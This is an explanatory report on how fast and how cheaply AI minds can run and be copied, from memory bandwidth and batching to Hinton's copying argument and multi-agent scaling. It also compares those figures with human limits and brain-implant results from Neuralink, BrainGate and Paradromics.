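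An operator can exceed 200 tokens a second by splitting the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. Eight chips would each read 5 gigabytes, which cuts the reading time per token from 5 milliseconds to 0.625 and raises the limit to 1,600 tokens a second. But the chips must also combine their partial results many times for each token. If these exchanges take 0.6 milliseconds per token in total, however many chips there are, eight chips produce a token every 1.225 milliseconds, or 816 a second. With 64 chips, the reading time falls to about 0.08 milliseconds and the speed reaches 1,475, so eight times as many chips give only 1.8 times the speed. Adding more chips would not raise the speed above 1,667, because the exchanges alone take 0.6 milliseconds.

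Cerebras designs its chips to spend less time reading from memory. Nvidia's main chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, while Cerebras uses static memory (SRAM) on the processor itself. SRAM is roughly 1,000 times faster to look things up in but takes far more space and money per gigabyte, according to aicentral, in *Cerebras*. Cerebras makes room for much more SRAM by keeping a silicon wafer whole instead of cutting it into many chips, as manufacturers normally do. OpenAI's deal with the company covers 750 megawatts of computing through 2028 and is worth about $10 billion.

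If SRAM delivered a thousand times the bandwidth, the example model's limit would be 200,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's services on Cerebras chips reach 750 to a little over 1,000 tokens a second. These models may well be larger than the example, but a gap that wide suggests that memory bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle. A model also has to process each token through dozens of layers in a fixed order, and moving data between wafers takes time.

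### Why speed costs more than volume

A chip that has just read a set of weights can use them for many people's tokens before reading the next set. Operators therefore serve users in batches, and the cost of reading the weights is shared. What they can't share is the stored record of each user's conversation, which the chip must also read for every token. With W bytes of weights, K bytes of conversation per user, n users and bandwidth B, each user gets

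B / (W + nK) tokens per second,

and the chip produces n times as many in total. The next table applies this to the same model and chip, assuming that each conversation takes half a gigabyte and the chip rents for $5 an hour.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | $7.03 |
| 10 | 178 | 1,778 | $0.78 |
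| 100 | 89 | 8,889 | $0.16 |
| 300 | 42 | 12,632 | $0.11 |

At 300 users the weights and conversations fill 190 gigabytes, about as much as such a chip can hold. Cutting the batch from 300 users to 100 doubles the speed each user gets and raises the cost per token by 42%. With 10 users, each gets about four times the speed they would at 300, at seven times the cost per token. Going from 10 users to one raises the speed another 11% and multiplies the cost by nine.

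Sharing weights across a batch saves less than the table implies when a model uses different weights for different tokens, because a large batch then needs more of the weights at each step. Still, the commercial premiums (twice the price for 2.5 times the speed, and three to six times the price for 4.5 times the speed) are about what one would expect from smaller batches.

Speculative decoding is a way round the limit of one token per reading. A small, quick model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, for which the chip reads the large model's weights only once. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If the small model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right, the average pass yields

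(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens.

Speculative decoding speeds up a model without changing the quality of its output, provided it uses the right acceptance rule. The speedup is largest for predictable text such as computer code, and it shrinks in big batches, where the processor has less idle time for checking guessed tokens.

### Speech, neurons and axons

People speak at about 160 words a minute, which is 3.6 tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed was 15 times that, and its fastest was about 210 times. Gimlet's target of 3,000 tokens a second would be more than 800 times as fast as speech.

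Speech is a poor measure of thought, however, because people do a great deal of thinking without words, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a one-line answer. A fairer test would time a person and a model on the same task, done to the same standard, and the ratio of their times would vary widely from task to task. The speech comparison does show how much a model's speed can change. OpenAI made one model write 14 times faster without retraining it, while nobody has sped up a person by a comparable amount.

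No known treatment makes healthy neurons or axons much faster, because their speed depends on their physical structure. Signal speed along an axon depends on its thickness and on myelin, the fatty insulation around it. In insulated axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed would take fibres with four times the cross-sectional area, which would not fit in the skull. After each spike, the protein channels that produce it need a millisecond or more to reset. Each spike also uses energy, and the brain has little to spare. Warming the tissue speeds up the channels, but a fever of even a few degrees is dangerous.

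Stimulants can make a tired person react sooner by raising alertness, without changing the brain's wiring. Researchers have also tried drugs that help rebuild myelin in people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that strips it away. At best, such a drug would bring a damaged nerve back towards normal speed.

### The argument for a speed explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the most dramatic argument about fast minds in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It starts from the observation that computers double in speed about every two years. Suppose this is how long it takes human-level minds to design the next generation, and that AIs running on those computers take over the work. After two years their speed doubles.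 They now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks that the process might still push speed to the limits of what is physically possible. The argument doesn't require the AIs to become any cleverer, only faster.

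Something loosely similar is already happening in software. OpenAI's Tibo Sottiaux said in an interview that the company's standard inference speed had risen about 60% in three months, according to 许 in *OpenAI高管预判：Codex与ChatGPT终将“消失*. Sottiaux also said that OpenAI had used its models to rewrite the software they run on, which cut the running cost of a model called Luna by about 80%. He predicted that a 14-fold speed-up would be close to the default within one or two years. These are an executive's claims about his own company's products, and three months is too short a period to show whether the intervals between doublings are shrinking.

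Bostrom illustrates what speed alone might do with an emulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four years of work would take it three and a half hours. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it. A teacup falling one metre would seem to take 75 minutes to reach the floor.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of emulated brains, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range. A brain does many things in parallel, so an operator could speed up an emulation by dividing its neurons among more processors. Twice as many processors would run for half as long, so an hour of the emulation's experience would cost the same. At high enough speeds, communication delays between processors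 would make each hour of experience cost more.

If Hanson's rule applied to today's fast modes, a token would have the same price at every speed, but a fast token costs two to six times as much as a standard one. The standard price is low because thousands of users share one set of weights. Emulations would each have their own synapses, which would change as they learned, so they could share much less, and running them slowly would not bring a large discount. Hanson's rule could therefore hold for emulations, if anyone can build them.

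### Slow steps

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Running experiments, making things in factories and waiting for people to reply to messages take as long as before. Amdahl's law, from the first section, applies here too, with f as the fraction of the project's time spent thinking and the mind's speed-up in place of the number of processors.

The mind in Bostrom's example thinks 10,000 times faster. If thinking takes up half of a project's time, the project finishes twice as fast. At 90% it finishes ten times as fast, and at 99% it finishes 99 times as fast. For a 2,000-hour year of work to go 1,000 times faster, everything except the thinking would have to take no more than 1.8 hours of that year.

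OpenAI ran into this problem at much lower speeds. Its coding agents work in a loop: the model chooses a step, a tool on the user's computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. One assignment can take dozens of rounds. Developments Today's *Why Faster Agent Loops Matter* reports that when OpenAI went from about 65 tokens a second to more than 1,000, delays elsewhere in the loop became noticeable. Suppose each round needs 650 tokens and two seconds of other work. A round takes 12 seconds at 65 tokens a second and 2.65 seconds at 1,000. The model is about 15 times faster, but the agent is only about 4.5 times faster because the other work now takes up three quarters of each round. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the benefit of fast mode is also mainly a higher rate of output, rather than a shorter wait for the first token.

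OpenAI still expects faster models to change research. Its staff commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company expects them to fit several such rounds into a working day. That is plausible where the experiments consist mostly of running a model, but a training run that needs eight hours of computing will still take eight hours, however quickly an AI interprets the results.

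The objection is weakest in mathematics and much of programming, where there is little to wait for. In other fields, a fast mind could change how it works. It might spend a subjective year choosing one experiment where a human laboratory would run ten, or replace some experiments with simulations. Amdahl's law treats f as fixed, so it can understate what a fast mind would achieve by reorganising the job. Even so, any step that nobody can skip or shorten sets a minimum time for the job.

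The same arithmetic applies to the speed explosion. Suppose that each two-year cycle consists of 18 months of design and six months of manufacturing, and that faster minds shorten only the design. Ten doublings then take about eight years, three for design and five for manufacturing, compared with 20 years at the old pace and four in Yudkowsky's version. From then on, speed doubles about every six months. That would still be very fast progress, but speed would never become infinite, and doubling it more often would require building chips faster.

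## Copying a trained model

A trained model is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run a second copy without training it again, and the copy has the same knowledge as the original. Each new doctor or engineer, by contrast, has to grow up and learn the profession from the beginning, so most of the cost of training an expert recurs each time.

### One more expert, one more copy

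LendingTree estimates that raising an American child to 18 costs a family $303,418 at 2026 prices, CBS News reports in *Raising a child now costs over $300,000*. The estimate assumes a couple on the median family income and subtracts tax breaks. USAFacts cites government data from 2015 showing that middle-income families spent $15,877 to $17,869 a year on a child, apparently in 2023 prices, or about $286,000 to $322,000 over 18 years.

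University and professional training add more time and money. An American doctor typically spends four years at college, four at medical school and at least three as a hospital resident, starting independent practice at 29 or later. If training a professional adds $200,000 (a guess, and too low for many doctors), the total is about half a million dollars and at least 25 years.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. But the final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs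 made up 23% of R&D computing spending at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12% at its rival Z.ai, so OpenAI's pattern seems to be normal.

Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 leading models. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, uses more recent Epoch AI data, in which the record cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, which is closer to doubling each year.

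If F is the cost of developing a model, c the cost of running one copy and H the cost of producing one human expert, then

cost of n experts = n × H, and cost of n copies = F + n × c.

If developing the model costs $5 billion (F) and raising and training a person costs $500,000 (H), the model costs as much as 10,000 people. Spread over a million copies, the development cost is $5,000 per copy. This comparison assumes that a copy can match a professional, but when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none of them could.

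The running cost c depends on what counts as a copy. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and an operator might use 16. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so 16 chips cost $24 to $48 an hour. Running them continuously for a year would cost $210,000 to $420,000, which is not far below the cost of a new professional.

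But those 16 chips can serve many users at once. If 100 agents share them, each costs 24 to 48 cents an hour, or $480 to $960 for a working year of 2,000 hours. Customers pay more than this, as GPT-6 Astra's output costs $7 an hour at standard speed, or $14,000 for a working year.

### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains that trained models, unlike brains, can be copied because of how engineers designed digital computers. Long before modern AI, they built these machines to do exactly what people tell them, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. In return, any compatible machine can run the same program, and two machines with the same weights do the same computation, apart from small rounding differences. Hinton calls such a model immortal because its owner could load the saved weights onto new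 computers even if every machine running it were destroyed.

A machine that learns could instead compute with low-power analog signals, meaning continuous voltages or currents, and learn to exploit the quirks of its own components. Its connection strengths would then suit only that piece of hardware. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the machine, and thinks brains work this way. Copying the strengths of one person's synapses into another person's brain would not transfer the knowledge, because the second person's neurons have different properties and connections.

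An analog machine can pass on what it has learned only through its behaviour. A new machine adjusts its weights until it behaves like the old one. Engineers also do this with digital models, and call it distillation. People teach each other through lessons and demonstrations, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. Digital models can also learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error. It scales much better than any procedure researchers have found for analog hardware.

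Mortal hardware may be easier to copy than Hinton suggests. In the LessWrong post *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023) argues that engineers could scan a trained analog chip, build an imperfect copy, and correct it with distillation. The result would be closer to the original than a copy made by distillation alone. This seems right for chips, which engineers can design to be readable, but doing it to a brain would require scanning technology that nobody has. Even on this account, copying would be laborious, while copying a digital model takes one command.

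### Eighty seconds or 6,500 years

Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises a January 2026 lecture in which Hinton said that a sentence carries about 100 bits from one person to another, while two digital agents can share a billion bits by averaging their connection strengths. The second figure is ten million times the first. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he put the digital figure at around a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections, which raises the ratio to ten billion.

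These ratios compare one exchange of weights with one sentence, however long each takes. It is more informative to compare rates. Sending a trillion one-byte weights over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes

(10¹² × 8) / 10¹¹ = 80 seconds.

Speech carries about 39 bits a second, by a common estimate, so one of Hinton's sentences takes two or three seconds. Reading out the same weights at that rate would take

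(10¹² × 8) / 39 ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 6,500 years.

The link is about 2.6 billion times as fast as speech, but teaching medicine doesn't require transmitting a doctor's synaptic strengths. A student who heard lectures for eight hours a day, 200 days a year, for eight years would receive 1.8 billion bits at 39 bits a second. That is 225 megabytes, or about 0.02% of the model's file, yet a course of roughly that length can produce a specialist. Evolution and childhood have already equipped the student's brain to understand the lectures, and the student learns much of the rest by practice. A teacher can also teach many students at once, and an author can reach millions of readers.

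Time to competence is a fairer measure. Eight years of professional training is about three million times as long as 80 seconds. The model's advantage is still enormous, but it is almost a thousand times smaller than the ratio of the two transmission rates.

### How copies pool what they learn

Developers already use the averaging that Hinton describes whenever they train a model on many chips. They load the same weights onto each group of chips and give each group different text. Every copy then works out how it would change each weight to predict its own text better. The system averages these proposals and applies the result everywhere, so all the copies are identical again before the next step. If g₁ to gₙ are the gradients, which give the direction in which each copy's error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step, then

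new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in all three copies of a model, and each copy trains on different text. If the changes computed from those texts are +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the average is +0.02, and the weight becomes 0.52 in every copy. Each copy has then learned a little from text that only the others saw.

Averaging the weights of several copies works only if the copies are similar. In two models that started from different random weights, the weight in the same position will usually do different jobs, so the average would do neither job well. Copies of one model can train separately for a while between averages, but after too long their weights become too different to average.

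Hinton's example is 10,000 copies that each read a different part of the internet. If that took three months, a single copy would need 2,500 years to read the same material. But the copies do not improve 10,000 times as fast, because averaging their proposed updates gives only one step in a more reliable direction. Random error in the direction shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so 10,000 copies reduce it by a factor of 100. Beyond some point a more accurate direction hardly helps, and further learning requires more steps, taken one after another.

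Hinton says this pooling is why chatbots have such broad knowledge. According to him, GPT-5 has about 1% as many connections as a human brain but thousands of times more knowledge. Both figures are uncertain, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size and there is no agreed way to measure how much a person knows. Still, large language models are trained on a wider range of text than any person has read, and developers fit that training into a few months by running it in parallel.

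Copies of a model mostly stop pooling what they learn when training ends. In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed, even if a million copies hold a million conversations in a day. What a user explains to one copy stays in that conversation, or in notes that the software saves as text and shows the model later. Developers can collect conversations and train the next version on them, and every copy of that version then shares what was learned.

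Developers have practical reasons not to keep training a model on the work it does, since new training can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and one customer's secrets might leak to another through the weights. The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. If they succeed, copies of a model could pool what they learn at work as well as in training. For now, people have the advantage in learning at work, since an employee learns something on most days, even if colleagues hear about it only in conversation.

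### How fast a population of copies could grow

Even without shared learning, cheap copying could increase the number of minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital populations could grow exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stopped them. Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware, and manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to cover the cost. A digital population could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. An operator could also delete an outdated mind and immediately start a full-grown copy of the latest version, whereas a new human needs nine months of gestation and then years to grow up.

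An agent may not need to earn much to pay for the hardware that another agent runs on. Amazon's Indiana site cost $50,000 per H100. At that price, 16 chips cost $800,000, or $8,000 per agent if 100 agents share them. An agent working around the clock would earn that much in about a year if it made 91 cents an hour above its running costs.

That could not continue indefinitely, because factories can make only so many chips and buyers want only so much work. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many top-end chips could be made with the projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, between 2025 and 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. An agent that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, so 33 to 171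 million of them would work as many hours as 145 to 750 million full-time employees. Delays in building data centres could postpone the arrival of this many agents.

Counts like these depend heavily on the method. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about seven million digital workers on the tasks its models could do. Dividing the available computing by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, gave only about 100,000. Epoch AI warned that its estimate did not mean seven million people were about to lose their jobs, because the models could not do many tasks however much computing they had.

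Li measured the world's capacity to run AI agents in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At 4.6× a year, capacity doubles every five and a half months. The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. Some of the new AI capacity will go to larger models or longer reasoning, so the number of agents may not grow as fast as capacity does.

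Shulman and Bostrom also consider how such growth would affect wages. If producers keep adding digital minds until the last one earns only what it costs to run, wages fall towards that running cost, which would be 24 to 48 cents an hour on the figures above. A person could not live on that, and Shulman and Bostrom expect people's survival to depend on redistribution. This conclusion follows if digital minds can do everything that people are paid for. If they can do only part of a job, their low cost might instead make the part left to humans more valuable.

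### What many copies achieve together

Copies are most useful when the work divides into separate jobs. If a thousand clients each need a contract checked, a thousand copies can check them all in the time one copy takes to check one. But because the copies are identical, they also share blind spots. Human lawyers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a clause that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest, so the same error could appear in a thousand contracts on the same day.

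Shared errors also limit what copies gain by checking one another. Suppose that n copies each estimate a number and someone takes the average. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then n copies are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent minds, and a million are worth two. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million are worth no more than ten. Operators can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions or information, or by mixing models from different developers. Human experts have correlated errors as well, particularly if they trained at the same school, but they differ in more ways than copies of one file do.

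*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that all used the same model. Performance rose as agents were added, then fell. The paper attributes the gains to varied perspectives and to agents correcting each other, so copies of one model are not fully redundant. The decline came from repeated information and conflicting lines of reasoning. It was worst in logic and abstract algebra, where replacing a single copy of Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, with a team of eight reduced accuracy by 27%. On factual questions, larger teams sometimes recovered part of the performance that smaller teams had lost.

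Token use in these teams grew with the square of team size, as expected if every agent reads what every other agent writes, because a group of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Fred Brooks described the problem in software teams in 1975, when he observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI agents, with each agent becoming more efficient as the team first grew, until coordination overhead began to dominate.

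*Silo-Bench* (2026) gives the starkest results. Each agent in a team held part of the information needed to solve a problem, and the benchmark compared the team's success rate with that of one agent that had all of it. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's performance. At 50 agents, the loss on the harder problems was 80% to 100%. The agents also communicated more sparsely as the teams grew, although they needed to exchange more. The comparison favours the single agent, which had nothing to communicate, so it is weak evidence about work too large for one agent to hold. It does show that splitting up a problem one agent could handle alone can be very wasteful.

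More agents can still finish more work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 raised the number of completed tasks for most models. But efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, as agents struggled to answer requests and submit finished tasks in time. If agents cost cents an hour, an operator might accept that much waste to finish sooner.

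How a team is organised also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, holding tools, prompts and computing constant. Errors spread further in teams with no central agent to check the work, and the overhead of teamwork did more harm on tasks that relied heavily on tools. Coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task.

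The models named in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may work together better. But better models also score higher on their own, and in the 2025 results, teams added less when the single agent already scored well. If a hard problem fits in one agent's context, extra chips may therefore help more by letting that agent think longer than by running copies for it to talk to.

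## Brain implants that connect to computers

Copies of a model can exchange their weights directly, while people have to talk or write to each other. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build implants that connect brains directly to computers. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he forecast that the implants would carry 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. By late 2026 the company's record was 11.32 bits a second.

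An implant might help a healthy person by sending their ideas to a computer faster than they can type, or by adding connections within the brain. So far, companies have mostly used implants to let paralysed people control computers with some of the speed that others get from a keyboard and mouse.

### From spikes to commands

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. To install it, a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull and a robot sews the threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Vance's *The Merge* describes this operation on Noland Arbaugh, who became the first recipient in January 2024. The electrodes sit next to neurons and pick up the small voltage changes when the neurons fire.

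Suppose each electrode takes 20,000 readings a second at 10 bits each. All of them together produce

1,024 × 20,000 × 10 ≈ 205 million bits a second,

far too much for a Bluetooth connection. The implant therefore sends only the spikes. A common way to find them, which Paradromics' *Preclinical Neural Signal Stability* describes, is to count a spike whenever the voltage on a channel (one electrode contact) crosses a threshold. The N1 chip also uses the shape of each spike to work out which neuron it came from, according to the investment firm Social Capital. It then sends the results in small packets to a phone or computer.

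There, a program called a decoder turns the spikes into commands. The simplest kind counts the spikes on each channel over a fraction of a second, multiplies each count n by a weight w, and adds the results:

rightward speed = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄n₁₀₂₄.

To set the decoder's weights, the user imagines a series of movements for about 20 minutes while the software identifies which channels respond. A neuron that fires more when the user tries to move right gets a positive weight, and one that fires less gets a negative weight. The decoder then moves the cursor dozens of times a second.

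The decoder's weights gradually go out of date because the electrodes shift and the brain's signals change. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company then trained its software on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings, much as AI developers train language models on unlabelled text. Some participants now need only about 10 minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked 20 months after its last calibration. People who already have an implant can benefit from such software improvements without another operation.

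Electrodes can also send signals into the brain, because a small current makes nearby neurons fire. In 2021 Neuralink published the design of a chip that can record and stimulate through 1,024 electrodes. The company plans to use stimulation in Blindsight, an implant for people with impaired vision. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Blindsight a status that speeds up its review, but Neuralink has not announced a date for a human trial. Other researchers have used stimulation to try to improve memory, which the next section covers.

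### What the trials have achieved

Neuralink's implant is still experimental. The company had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the FDA approved its first pivotal trial, the stage that normally comes before an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end.

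Neuralink measures cursor control with Webgrid, a game in which the player selects whichever square of a grid lights up. Arbaugh plays it every day, and so do the company's monkeys, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Researchers commonly score such tasks as

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right selections − wrong selections) / seconds,

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 30 by 30, each correct selection is worth 9.8 bits, so a player who makes one a second, with no mistakes, scores 9.8 bits a second.

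An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Neuralink figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. Several of Neuralink's participants have reached that range. In October 2026 the company announced that one participant, P15, had set a record of 11.32 bits a second, up from 10.39. Chip.pl warns against comparing this with other laboratories' results, because laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods.

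Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each assigned to a letter. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that in a separate trial for people who cannot speak, one participant produced 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in the first week. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the pace of conversation.

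Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery, which temporarily reduced his control of the cursor. His performance later recovered to more than double the previous record for a brain implant. For the second participant, surgeons reduced the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported in August 2024 that no threads had pulled back. According to Tesla Mag, the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants after Arbaugh, and Neuralink says the device has caused no serious adverse effects. These are the company's own results, from a small group of volunteers.

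BrainGate, a group of university and hospital researchers that has tested implants since 2004, published a typing study in March 2026. Participants saw a QWERTY keyboard on a screen, with each letter assigned to a finger and a movement (up, down or curled). They attempted the movements, a decoder turned their brain activity into letters, and a language model corrected the text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

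Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of the two participants had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The difference in speed matters because people who have lost their speech need such a system most. BrainGate has had more success with speech. According to Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, a man with ALS used a BrainGate implant at home for nearly two years, with over 99% of words correct.

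Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, advertises a much higher rate. Its paper *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. To get these results, researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from the part of the brain that handles hearing, and used software to guess the tones. They then calculated how much information the guesses contained about the real sequence.

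This is a good test of the electrodes and software, and it shows that an implant can pick up far more than 10 bits a second from a brain. But the information came from a loudspeaker, and the implant recorded it as it entered the brain, so the sheep didn't have to decide or communicate anything. Paradromics says the result is 10 to 20 times higher than what people achieved in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials, but those people had to choose every letter or target themselves.

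### What an implant costs

The investor Social Capital estimates that Neuralink's device and the operation to implant it cost $40,000 to $50,000 per patient. Participants in the company's trials pay nothing. Development has cost much more. Three of Neuralink's funding rounds raised a total of $1.135 billion: $205 million in 2021, $280 million in 2023 and $650 million in 2025.

At Amazon's Indiana data centre, $50,000 bought the computing power of one H100, which is about twice Carlsmith's central estimate of a brain's computing power. A brain implant at the same price gives its user roughly the control over a computer that other people get from a mouse. That can transform the life of a paralysed person but would add very little for anyone who can already use a mouse.

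A person can start using an implant soon after receiving it. Neuralink's second participant left hospital the day after surgery and was moving a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant to a computer. Supply is a bigger constraint. The number of participants grew by roughly one a month during 2026, but Social Capital reports a target of 10,000 implants a year by 2030.

### Ten bits a second

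Even a perfect implant might not make communication much faster, if the brain has little more to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whether people are perceiving, remembering or acting. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word is about five characters long, and each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The rate is therefore

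2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

Slow fingers could explain that result, so Zheng and Meister turn to a sport that separates looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 2⁶⁵ (the paper misprints the first exponent as 16), so picking out one of them takes 65 bits:

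65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits a second.

Competitors tend to split their time about equally between looking and moving. If the hands were the main constraint, moving should take much longer.

Memory contests give similar rates. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in 4.9 bits a second over five minutes, and a champion at memorising shuffled cards took in 17.7. The senses collect about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister call the ratio between the two rates, a factor of 100 million, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

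Ten bits a second is a round number for a fairly wide range, all of it far below a megabit a second. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It also gives two very different figures for language. Listening to speech at 160 words a minute comes to 13 bits a second at one bit per character, but a study of 17 languages puts speech at 39. The higher figure, which Paradromics also uses, assumes each syllable can be predicted only from the one before it, while a listener can use the whole conversation.

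The table applies the typing calculation to the results from implants, ignoring errors.

| Task | Who did it | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying text on a keyboard | Advanced typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Selecting squares (Neuralink) | One participant, record | About one a second | 11.32 |
| Attempted speech (Neuralink) | One participant, first week | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
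| Imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | Participants, best result | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Attempted finger movements (BrainGate) | Faster of two participants | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Hearing tones (Paradromics) | Sheep | Continuous stream | Over 200 |

Every human result is close to or below 10 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister predict that this will continue. They expect that if Musk had an implant, his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could just as well use a telephone. They call the contrary belief the Musk illusion. People could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think them all at once, but thoughts come one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

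So far the records fit this prediction better than Musk's forecast, which would require a ninefold increase to reach its first milestone of 100 bits a second. But Webgrid itself may limit the score, because players must notice and react to each new target. Neuralink is also testing a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target instead of following the path a hand would take. If users still score around 10 bits a second with it, that will be better evidence that the limit is in the brain.

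### Replies to the ten-bit estimate

One of several objections Zheng and Meister consider comes from a 1970 report of a woman who could apparently memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots after seeing it for two minutes. That would take 83 bits a second, which they round to 100. No supporting reports have followed, and people with such a memory ought to win memory contests easily.

It is harder to rule out that the brain absorbs a lot of information unconsciously. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. Their visual systems adapted to a 40-degree range of angles instead of 180, a change of only about two bits. This shows that one kind of unconscious learning needs very little information, but other kinds may need more.

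Paradromics has published a reply by its head, Matt Angle. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts that people make decisions slowly and that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up their thinking. He even adds a calculation in support. Describing the position of 14 major joints, with 10 possible positions each, 10 times a second takes

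14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second,

so the body could carry out far more detailed instructions than the mind seems to give it.

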